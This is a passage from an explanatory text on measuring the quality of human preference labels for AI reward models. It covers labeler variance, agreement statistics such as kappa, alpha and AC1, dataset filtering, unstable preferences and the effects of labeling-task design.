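log-odds(i picks L) = (q_L − q_R) + (a + a_i) + Σ_k (w_k + w_ik) × (x_Lk − x_Rk)

The term a is the average preference for the left side, and a_i is labeler i's departure from it. Each x_k measures a feature such as length, w_k is its average weight, and w_ik is labeler i's departure from that average. The regression models the departures on each feature as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ_k, which is estimated from the data. If τ_k is zero, all labelers give the feature the same weight.

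Survey researchers call such varying weights random slopes. Beullens and Loosveldt mention a study of aircraft noise that used them to let the link between respondents' psychiatric status and their annoyance vary between interviewers.

Suppose labelers' weights on length have an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation τ of 0.4, and the answers in each pair differ by one unit of length. When two answers are equally good, a labeler one standard deviation above the average picks the longer one 67% of the time, compared with 48% for a labeler one standard deviation below. The intraclass correlation for choosing the longer answer is about 0.04. The design effect therefore still applies to paired comparisons, but to each weight separately. With 40 labelers, the standard error of the average weight can't fall below 0.4 / √40 = 0.06, however many comparisons they make.

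Individual labelers are easier to measure when each one does many comparisons. After 500 comparisons, the standard error of one labeler's weight is roughly 0.1, small enough to distinguish a weight of 0.7 from one of −0.1. After 25 comparisons, it is roughly 0.4, as large as the real differences between labelers.

The quality term is hard to separate from the labelers' average taste for length. If several labelers judge each pair, the regression can estimate q_L − q_R separately for each pair. But that estimate will include the average taste for length, which pushes every judgment of the pair in the same direction, so the regression can recover only the differences between labelers' weights. If each pair has one label, the company needs an outside measure of quality. Without one, length and quality will be as hard to separate as in the attorneys' original comparisons. In both cases, random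 assignment makes differences between labelers interpretable but doesn't separate the average bias from quality. The preference for the left side is easier to separate from quality, since the software can put each output on the left half the time.

Labelers also differ in how consistently they choose. Brunton-Smith and colleagues developed a survey model in which interviewers can affect the spread of their respondents' answers as well as the average. A labeler who compares responses carelessly chooses almost at random, which pulls the estimated weight on every feature toward zero. So a low weight on length may mean that the labeler ignores length in particular or that they ignore everything. The company can tell which by checking whether the labeler responds to clear differences in quality.

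### How the census reduced its reliance on interviewers

The US Census Bureau responded to interviewer variance by removing much of the interviewer's role. For the 1950 census, it ran experiments in ten district offices in Ohio and Michigan, according to the National Academies' *Past Census Research Programs*. In four districts, it assigned work so that researchers could trace variation in the answers to differences between enumerators (the census term for interviewers). In the other six, it tried new procedures, including self-enumeration, where residents fill in the form themselves.

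A former Census Bureau employee describes the results in the National Research Council's *Innovations in the Decennial Census of Population and Housing*. Enumerators made many errors on all but the simplest questions, and often made them consistently throughout their assigned area. These errors were typically larger than the error from questioning only a sample of people. The findings suggested that the census would be more accurate if residents completed the forms themselves wherever feasible, and that for many questions a well-run sample could be more accurate than a full count.

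Amstat News' *Morris Hansen* reports that Hansen, one of the Bureau's leading statisticians, had a practical reason for the change. Interviewers might not use the right words, so the Bureau could give respondents the questionnaire instead. In 1960, the postal service delivered forms to every occupied home, and enumerators collected them. By 1970, about 60% of households received and returned the form by mail, and by 1980 the procedure covered about 95% of the population.

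The change removed one source of error but introduced others. Bogue (1965), in *The Pros and Cons of "Self-Enumeration"*, agreed that enumerators had added bias and variance. But after reviewing the 1960 results, he concluded that self-enumeration had not improved coverage, had left more questions unanswered and had not reduced misclassification. He thought the evidence was too weak to favor either method. Accuracy was not the only argument for self-enumeration, which was also expected to be cheaper and faster.

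Bogue added that a small minority of enumerators caused most of the trouble. The intraclass correlation (ρ) can't show this, because it summarizes all the differences between labelers in one number. If two labelers out of 40 score about one standard deviation above everyone else, they alone produce a ρ of roughly 0.05, and a company could retrain those two. If the same ρ came from small differences among all 40, retraining two of them would barely change it.

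Labeling has no exact equivalent of self-enumeration, in which respondents fill out the survey form themselves, because the labeler's own judgment is the data. The closest substitute is to ask the person who wrote the request to judge the response, but their feedback may favor sycophancy more than another labeler's would.

### Errors that all labelers share

Interviewer variance measures how far people depart from their group's average, so it can't detect an error in the average. If all 40 labelers add the same 0.8 for length, τ and the intraclass correlation for choosing the longer answer are zero, and the design effect is 1.

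A low ρ can therefore accompany a large bias. Olson and colleagues make the same point about interviewers, whose age, sex or manner can bias answers even when the intraclass correlation is small. Training could also make labelers more alike by teaching them all the same mistake, so even if ρ falls after training, that doesn't show that the labels have become more accurate.

Repeating the work with similar people has the same weakness. After the 1950 census, the Bureau sent enumerators back to 3,500 small areas and 22,000 households to find out whom it had missed. From this second survey, it estimated a net undercount of 2.1 million people, or 1.4% of the counted population. Later demographic analysis raised the estimate to perhaps 5 to 5.5 million. As the National Research Council history explains, the recheck was likely to miss the same people the census had missed.

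## What agreement statistics measure and what they miss

Developers who publish preference data usually describe its quality with an agreement statistic, which summarizes how often different labelers gave the same item the same label. Several such statistics are in use, and one can be below zero while another is close to one for the same set of labels.

### Five measures of agreement

| Statistic | Formula | Question it answers |
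|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A_o | How often do two labelers choose the same label? |
| Cohen's kappa | (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e), with A_e = Σ_k p_1k × p_2k | How far do these two labelers agree beyond what their own label frequencies would produce? |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − D_o / D_e, with D_e from each labeler's own frequencies | The same, when some disagreements are larger than others |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − D_o / D_e, with D_e from all labels pooled | How well would other labelers from the same pool reproduce the labels? |
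| Gwet's AC1 | (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e), with A_e = 2p(1 − p) for two categories | How much agreement is left after removing lucky guesses? |

A_o is the share of items on which two labelers agree, averaged over all pairs of labelers if there are more than two. A_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The first labeler puts a share p_1k of the items in category k, and the second puts a share p_2k in it. D_o is the average distance between two labels on the same item, and D_e is the average distance expected by chance. In AC1, p is the share of all labels in one of the two categories.

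Percent agreement is hard to compare across projects because the amount of agreement expected by chance varies. Two people who choose at random agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Adding a "tie" button can therefore lower agreement even if labelers judge as well as before. The other four statistics correct for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance.

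Kappa and alpha estimate chance agreement differently. If one labeler flags many outputs as harmful and another flags few, kappa builds part of that difference into its estimate of chance agreement, A_e, while alpha counts all of it as unreliability. In their 2008 survey of these statistics, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha or a close relative for judging whether a labeling procedure is reproducible. They add that kappa and alpha usually have similar values, and that the gap shrinks with more labelers. Alpha also works with any number of labelers and with missing labels.

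Weighted kappa suits ordered scales, such as "slightly better" to "much better". Developers often use quadratic weights, so a disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. In preference data, if one labeler finds A slightly better and another finds B slightly better, this counts as a small disagreement even though they chose opposite winners. A disagreement over whether A is slightly or much better counts at least as much, even though both labelers chose A. A team that reduces its ratings to wins and losses before training needs to know how much labelers disagree about the winner and can ignore disagreements about the margin.

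### When one answer is rare

Suppose two labelers check 100 outputs for harmful content. Each flags five, with no overlap, so they agree that the other 90 are safe. Two labelers who each flag 5% of outputs would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05. If each labeler instead flags half the outputs and they again agree on 90, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80.

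| Share each labeler flags | Both flag | One flags | Neither flags | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Statisticians call the first row a paradox because agreement is high and kappa is low. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, designed AC1 to avoid it. In Gwet's account, two raters can agree by chance only if at least one of them guesses, and a guess matches the other rating half the time. Gwet estimates the share of items with guessing as 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels split evenly and falls toward zero as more of them fall in one category. The estimated chance agreement is half of that share, or 2p(1 − p). Xie (2013) also prefers AC1 to kappa for unordered categories.

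Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. They show that when a category is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of one coder's uses of that category that the other coder matched. In the first row that proportion is zero, so the labelers didn't agree on any of the harmful outputs the company wants to find. If three of each labeler's five flags had matched, kappa would be 0.58. AC1 would rise only from 0.89 to 0.96, so it barely reflects the change the company cares about.

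When one category is rare, kappa depends on very few items. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI systems use what they know of a user's preferences, one labeler accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so kappa was zero. In another check, agreement was 97.75%, chance agreement was 97.77%, and kappa was −0.010. These values don't show that the labelers were bad at spotting faulty items, since the sample contained hardly any. Artstein and Poesio cite a rule from the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff that each category should appear often enough to yield at least five agreements by chance. For a category that labelers use 5% of the time, that takes 5 / 0.05² = 2,000 random items. A project can use fewer if it deliberately adds harmful items, but it then has to report the proportion of harmful items, because kappa changes with it.

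The choice between the two statistics can change how consistent the labels in a dataset appear. When each labeler flags 5% of the outputs, the same labels can give a kappa of −0.05 and an AC1 of 0.89. The usual verbal grades for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", do not apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

Gwet's derivation of AC1 also assumes that raters who don't guess are always right. If two labelers share a bias and confidently make the same mistake, their ratings would therefore both count as correct.

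### Perfect agreement without validity

Two labelers who always choose the longer answer will agree on every pair. If the longer answer appears on the left half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa and AC1 both equal 1. But if length is unrelated to quality in these pairs, their labels are right only half the time.

The way a project records choices can expose such a habit or hide it. If the software records "longer" and "shorter" instead of "left" and "right", every label in this example is "longer", so chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). Recoding the labels by a suspected feature is an easy way to find a lopsided split, though a split can be lopsided for good reasons, as when the longer answers are better.

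### Random and patterned disagreement

Labelers disagree in practice, and the harm to the data depends on how they disagree. Suppose two projects each have two labelers who agree on 80% of pairs, giving a kappa of 0.60, and who each supply half of the final data. In both projects, the longer answer is the better one in 80% of pairs. In the first project, each labeler makes random mistakes on about 11% of pairs. In the second, one labeler is always right and the other always picks the longer answer.

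| | Random slips | One labeler follows length |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correct labels, all pairs | 89% | 90% |
| Correct labels where the shorter answer is better | 89% | 50% |
| Measured accuracy of a model that always picks the better answer | 89% | 90% |
| Measured accuracy of a model that always picks the longer answer | 73% | 90% |

The second project has slightly more correct labels, but a reward model can't learn from them when a short answer should be preferred. Testing the model on held-out labels from the same two people doesn't reveal this problem, because a perfect model and one that only measures length both score 90%.

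In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated this problem with simulated data, for which they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 examples with one feature and five possible labels, added errors to the labels, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples and tested it on the rest. They scored the network against both the labels with errors and the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of error, covering kappas from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the link between feature and label.

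When the errors were random, the network did not learn them, even at very low kappas. Its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because errors in the test labels made some of its correct answers count as wrong. Reidsma and Carletta then simulated a coder who overuses the rarest label. The network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels had the same bias, measured accuracy exceeded true accuracy when kappa was low enough. This happened below a kappa of about 0.55 when the link between feature and label was very strong, but it could happen even above 0.8 when the link was weak.

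Researchers in the field commonly treated agreement of 0.8 as good and 0.67 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta trace the rule to Krippendorff's 1980 remark that correlations calculated from hand-coded data tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. Krippendorff was discussing a different use of the data and assumed that errors were random. He later called 0.8 a low standard, while medical researchers often use a scale that counts 0.5 as moderate agreement. The lower cutoff is still in use. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) sorts its questions into agreed and disputed ones at an alpha of 0.667 and takes the majority answer as correct for the agreed ones.

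Artstein and Poesio accept the simulation but object to dropping the requirement for agreement. They argue that a model may learn well from noisy labels, but someone still has to show that the labels capture something real, which is hard to do when coders can't agree. The two positions are compatible because low agreement is a reason to doubt the guideline, even though high agreement is no reason to trust the labels. Using a cutoff is no substitute for examining the disagreements.

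Reidsma and Carletta propose one such check, which tests whether one coder's labels predict the other's on the items where the two disagree. If the disagreements are random, they shouldn't. The test needs at least three categories, because with only two, coders who disagree have always chosen opposite labels. For preference labels, a project can instead check how often each labeler picked the longer answer in the disputed pairs. If the disagreements were random slips, each labeler would pick it about half the time. In the second project above, the biased labeler picked it every time. The check would miss a bias toward length that both labelers shared equally.

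### Agreement in preference datasets

The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers corresponds to a kappa of 0.46 if each side of the screen wins half the comparisons and there are no ties. According to *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), Anthropic reported 63% agreement with its labelers in 2022, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.26 under the same assumptions. Only one person labeled each item in Anthropic's dataset, so it can't be used to calculate agreement between labelers. When the 2025 study had other people label some of the same items, they matched the original labels 59% of the time, and alpha among the new labelers was 0.25.

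More recent figures for unfiltered labels are in a similar range. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three people compared 150 pairs of outputs from AI agents. They were unanimous on 51% of the pairs, compared with an expected 25% if each had tossed a coin, and alpha was 0.350. Kappa between any two of them ranged from 0.12 to 0.63. On a filtered set of pairs, replacing one person with a machine-generated label raised alpha from 0.383 to 0.496. *PADMÉ* takes this as a sign that the machine's labels reflect the consensus more consistently than any one person's. That may be true, but alpha would also rise if the machine followed a cue that all three people liked.

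Much of the disagreement between labelers can come from a single option, such as a tie. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people scored 120 pairs of answers. After the researchers excluded the person who agreed least with the rest, alpha for the other five was 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person had chosen a tie and the other a winner. When both chose a winner, kappa averaged 0.68. These labelers disagreed more about when to call a tie than about which answer was better, and a clearer rule for ties might settle much of that disagreement.

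By comparison, agreement in the chip company NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets looks exceptionally high. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons by specialists and other paid labelers. The researchers credit strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying labels and disputed items. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much removal can contribute. Three to five people labeled each pair, and the weighted kappa of their raw labels was 0.489. The researchers kept the three most similar labels per pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to a tie raised it to 0.878.

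Keeping only the most similar labels raises agreement even when the labels are random. Suppose five people choose between two answers by tossing coins. At least three of the five tosses must match, so keeping the three most similar labels gives perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer, where the scale has six steps and some pairs had only three labels, but it still pushes kappa up. The filtered kappa describes how similar the remaining labels are, and the raw kappa of 0.489 is a better guide to how far two of the project's labelers agree.

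Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also filtered their data for *Omni-Reward*, discarding the 15% of items on which their three labelers had conflicting preferences. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the data vendor had people review every rating at least twice, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. If reviewers changed ratings or sent them back, the later kappa no longer measures agreement between independent judgments.

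Filtering may help training, because some outlying labels are careless. But the discarded pairs are the ones people found hard or contentious. The reward model still has to score such answers once the main model produces them, and will do so by extending what it learned from easier cases.

### Error or difference of values

Whether to discard pairs that annotators labeled differently depends on why they disagreed. Many AI researchers, like content analysts, treat disagreement as a sign of a mistake or an unclear rule. They then reduce the labels to a majority vote.

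Others want to keep the disagreement. In 2022 the computational linguist Barbara Plank named it "human label variation", a term now widely used, and argued that researchers should study and model it instead of removing it. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labeling and concluded that the field wrongly treats people as noisy sensors of a single truth. They cite findings that labelers are more likely to flag hate speech that targets their own racial group, and that men judging whether a street is safe miss risks that women report. A majority vote would erase such differences whenever the people who notice the problem are in the minority. High agreement can also partly reflect pressure on workers. According to Munir and colleagues, those in insecure jobs may give the answers they think the client wants, for fear of losing pay.

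The argument for keeping dissenting labels is strongest for questions of offense, safety and taste. It gives no reason to keep the label of an annotator who overlooked an invented fact. Preference guidelines cover both questions of judgment and questions of fact, so neither keeping every dissenting label nor treating them all as errors can be right for a whole dataset.

Keeping the disagreement has practical benefits, but the evidence is mixed. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same small reward model on majority labels and on "soft" labels, which record the share of people who preferred each answer. If three of four labelers choose A, the soft label is 0.75, and the matching reward gap is ln 3, or 1.10 points. A majority label treats the same pair as a certain win and pushes the gap wider. With MultiPref, a public preference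 dataset, soft labels gave lower accuracy than majority labels on one benchmark (71.7% against 75.9%) and higher accuracy on another (59.3% against 57.1%). With HelpSteer3, they were slightly better on both. During reinforcement learning, the model that used majority labels deteriorated quickly as training exploited errors in its scores.

Soft labels don't show why annotators disagree either. A 50–50 split gives a reward gap of zero whether everyone was indifferent or two groups had strong, opposing preferences. Fang and colleagues therefore have their model predict a variance as well as an average score for each answer. Comparisons alone can't determine both, so the researchers add coarse quality labels, which in their experiments came from other AI models. This version did better, though the extra labels may account for part of the gain.

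Several kinds of evidence help to tell error from a difference of values. One is whether people give the same answer when they repeat a comparison, since a choice that reverses by itself is weak evidence of a value. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people gave the same answer after three days on 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Facts from outside the labeling process can also settle some cases. For example, if labelers disagree about whether an answer invents a promise, the project can check the original email. If labelers write down their reasons, as they did for both HelpSteer preference datasets, the project can also show each person the other's reason. Someone who missed an error will usually change their label, while someone who prefers a warmer tone has no reason to. The project should calculate agreement before sharing reasons, because the labels are no longer independent afterwards.

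Disagreement that follows group lines is hard to interpret. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of them. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too.

Four people who guess will sometimes split with both experts on one side and both crowdworkers on the other, so one such split doesn't establish a difference between the groups. A better test uses all comparisons where two people chose A and two chose B. If group membership makes no difference, the two experts should agree in one third of them, because only one of the three ways to divide four people into pairs puts the experts together. A clearly higher share would show that the groups judge differently,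 but not which group is right, or whether the experts know more or just have different tastes.

Jha also shows how such differences can stay hidden. Expert labels and crowd labels ranked the dataset's six models in the same order because many of the differences canceled out. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, changing the labelers would have an 86% chance of changing at least one model's rank. Reward models are trained on labels one pair at a time, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the labels are safe to train on.

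### What to report

An agreement report allows readers to judge a dataset if it contains:

- Who the labelers were, how the project chose them, how many labeled each item and whether they worked independently. Krippendorff asks for at least three coders who follow written instructions fixed in advance. Jha adds that an AI judge's "agreement with humans" means little unless the report names the humans, since three AI judges matched the crowd 4 to 7 percentage points more often than the experts.
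- How the project selected the items that several people labeled, and how common each answer was among them.
- Agreement on the raw labels, then again after each filter, with the number of labels and items that the filter removed.
- The full table of who chose what, so that readers can calculate any coefficient themselves and see agreement on rare answers, on ties and on the winner.
- The name of the coefficient, the weights and a confidence interval. A test of whether agreement beats chance adds little, because almost any serious effort will.
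- Agreement for each pair of labelers, and whether the disputed items have something in common, such as topic or a large difference in length.
- The individual labels with anonymous labeler codes. Jha had to leave out two well-known datasets: HelpSteer2 came without labeler identities, and in PRISM no two people had rated the same item.
- Accuracy on a set of items whose answers come from outside the group of labelers, reported separately from agreement.

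## Unstable opinions and the effects of task design

A labeler may judge the same pair of drafts differently on different occasions. Someone who prefers draft A on Monday may prefer draft B on Thursday, or may choose B because a different comparison came just before. Two people with identical tastes can therefore disagree, so researchers can't interpret disagreement between labelers until they know how stable each person's answers are.

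### How people arrive at an answer

People don't always go through the four steps of answering a question (comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response) in order. Eckman and colleagues (2024) explain that people also return to earlier steps. For instance, a labeler who sees a "much better" button may go back to look for a large difference.

Each step in answering a question takes effort, and people often save some of it by giving the first acceptable answer, which survey researchers call satisficing. Eckman and colleagues collect evidence of this from surveys. Eye-tracking shows that respondents don't read every option when asked to select all that apply. Many skip the instructions, and few click on a definition if they think they already know the term. When a "yes" brings follow-up questions, some people learn to answer "no". A labeler who has to write an explanation after every "much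 better" has a similar reason to choose "slightly better".

A tired labeler may take shortcuts, such as clicking at random, which adds noise, or picking whichever answer looks more polished, which adds bias. If most tired labelers pick the more polished answer, they share that bias.

### Answers without a stable opinion

The four steps assume that people can find or form an opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared answers that the same people had given to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the correlation was so low that many people seemed to be answering at random. The standard term for an answer with no opinion behind it is "non-attitude". Ghafouri and colleagues, who review this research, write that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. But people with settled views can also answer a vague question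 inconsistently, because they may read it differently each time.

Psychologists also describe constructed preferences, which people form while answering, from whatever comes to mind. The same person may choose A over B and then give B the higher score on a numerical scale. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Such answers still carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a company can reasonably train on a weak preference, such as when a labeler prefers the warmer draft in three contexts out of four. They object to treating that preference like a non-attitude, or like a choice that depends on wording or order.

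In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold to a preference they have just given. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices on a second screen. Four times per person, that screen presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the same person praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

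The experiment measures how people defend a choice, so it doesn't show that they would choose differently a second time. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and written an explanation anyway, since 40% showed some awareness of what had happened. The experiment still gives projects a reason to be careful with written explanations, because a labeler's stated reason may describe the answer on the screen rather than what led to the choice.

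### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar requests that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

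| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required (1 = identical) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similar pairs found | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median labeler | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM rates are far apart, and an appendix gives another count at the same similarity cutoff, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%). Neither count is a reliable measure of how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical requests and identical answers. In the other 71, one answer may have deserved a higher score. In the larger count, the rate stays at 54–55% whether the requests are identical or only loosely alike. A rate of self-contradiction should fall as the requests become more alike, so much of this one probably reflects differences between the answers.

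The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of requests. The researchers judged one request more harmful than the other in four of these pairs, so different scores were appropriate. In the other three pairs, which are a better test, 29.2% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One labeler gave 100 to a request for instructions on running a nuclear reactor unsafely and 0 to a reworded version.

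A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the interpretation of the results depends on that judgment. In the reactor pair, labelers scored one version 15 points higher on average. If the two requests are equivalent, the wording created a bias that many labelers shared, but if they aren't, some of the apparent inconsistency was correct labeling.

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues took only the PRISM cases in which the request, the answer and the model were identical. The scores in these 44 cases differed by 15 to 90 points, and they sorted the cases by the likely cause of the difference.

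| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

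These 44 cases show that people sometimes score identical material very differently, but not how often, because the researchers selected cases with different scores. The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of these cases but could be a tiny share of all labels.

Identifying the causes also takes judgment, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They coded each case on features such as the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, then used these features to choose a category. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes and take this pattern as support for their categories, but the type of content had helped determine which category each case received. The person who scored the greeting 10 and then 100 may have had no opinion, or may have misused the scale once.

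### The 18.6% result

The study's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent labelers changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This part of the analysis doesn't use repeated items. It sorts the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculates for each labeler and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the labeler's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that labeler's scores

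A ratio near 1 means that the labeler's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose a theme has five prompts ranging from mild to severe, and the expected variance is 900 for each of two labelers. One scores the prompts 90, 90, 95, 100 and 100, for a ratio of 0.02. The other scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, for a ratio of 0.89. By this measure the first labeler has stronger preferences, although the second may have judged every prompt correctly.

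Labelers with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency tends to go with more permissive verdicts. Part of the link may come from the scale, since someone who finds a whole theme very harmful will give scores near 100, where there is little room for variation.

The researchers then simulated panels of five labelers and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of labelers reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all labelers on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts. It would be about 91 if the 18.6% figure covers only the 17 prompts, or about 150 if it covers both counts together. With 150 prompts, removing inconsistent labelers would have changed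 only about 11% of the verdicts.

A filter that keeps the people with higher harm scores will make borderline prompts more likely to be labeled "harmful", whether or not those people are more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues had no outside standard for judging which verdicts were right, and they say it is an open question whether the filter would improve a reward model.

### The same comparison three days later

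Asking people the same question again is a more direct test. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study, did this after three days and found 68% agreement. For questions from their own ChatGPT history, participants compared two answers, one of which drew on personal facts about them. They couldn't see their earlier choices the second time. They made the same choice again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first marked an answer "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had marked it "slightly better".

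Strong preferences should be more stable, but this sample is too small to establish that. Even if all the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −7 to 37 percentage points. The changes also included switches to "about the same" as well as reversals. Some participants may have remembered their first answers, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

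An agreement of 68% may sound poor, but the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for people who don't always choose the same way. If someone picks their usual favorite with probability p each time, and there are no ties, two answers match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. Two people with the same tastes and the same p would also agree 68% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so that much disagreement doesn't have to come from different values.

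The 68% would also result if people had firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and chose at random in the rest. A company would want to keep the weak preferences in the first case and drop the random choices in the second. A third round wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer, or letting them say they have no preference, is more useful.

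Wu's study suggests that errors in close comparisons do the most damage. Wu trained small reward models after reversing 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF. One model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs when the reversed labels came from the pairs with the smallest gaps in reward, and on 23% when they came from the pairs with the largest gaps. This test is harsher than ordinary instability, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas labelers who guess at random would get about half of them right.

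### Five screens for the same tweets

Task design can change labels even when the material stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, using one of five screen designs. Each design collected three labels for each of the same 3,000 tweets. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each design. They measured accuracy as the average of the model's success rates on flagged and unflagged tweets, using test labels from all five designs.

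| Design | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
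| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Because the assignment was random, the screen designs probably caused the differences in how often people flagged tweets. The single screen produced the fewest flags of both kinds, which is consistent with people ticking one box and moving on. Its labels also produced the least accurate model for offensive language. The effects on the models were modest, at most 3 percentage points, and there is no outside standard for judging which design came closest to the truth.

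The majority labels from different designs also disagreed considerably, with alphas of 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. But a different group of people used each design, with only three people labeling each tweet, so some of this disagreement would have appeared even between two groups using the same design.

An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarize, partly contradicts the 2023 experiment. People labeled 40.0% of tweets offensive on a single screen but 33.8% or 35.4% on two screens, depending on the order. In the 2023 experiment, splitting the screens raised this figure. A company can expect the layout to affect the labels, but can't predict from these studies whether splitting the screens will raise or lower the share labeled offensive.

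The order of the tweets mattered too. Beck and colleagues (2024) found that people were less likely to flag tweets they saw later. Fatigue could explain this, but so could contrast, where one very hateful tweet makes the next seem mild. According to Eckman and colleagues, the experiment couldn't separate such explanations. People's standards can also change over weeks or months, which calls for different checks.

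### Newer evidence from preference tasks

In their May 2026 course, Eckman and colleagues still rely on the tweet studies for their advice on screens and item order. Those studies asked people to categorize single texts, so their findings may not apply when people compare two answers.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a preference task, although its participants compared clips of driving in a simple game. The car earns points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. It may earn more points in one clip but make better decisions in the other, so people can reasonably disagree about which clip is "better". Changing only the wording of the question moved choices toward the intended meaning of "better", but the effect was statistically significant only for some meanings and settings. Training people to apply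 a particular meaning worked more reliably in the original game. When they had to apply it somewhere new, the effect disappeared for one of the meanings, perhaps because the task was too tiring.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for a descriptive task. People rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again much later with the answers in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Two random ratings would be that close about half the time, but the result still suggests stable judgments. Different people agreed much less, with an alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity. So people can be consistent with themselves while applying different standards.

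### What to change in the task

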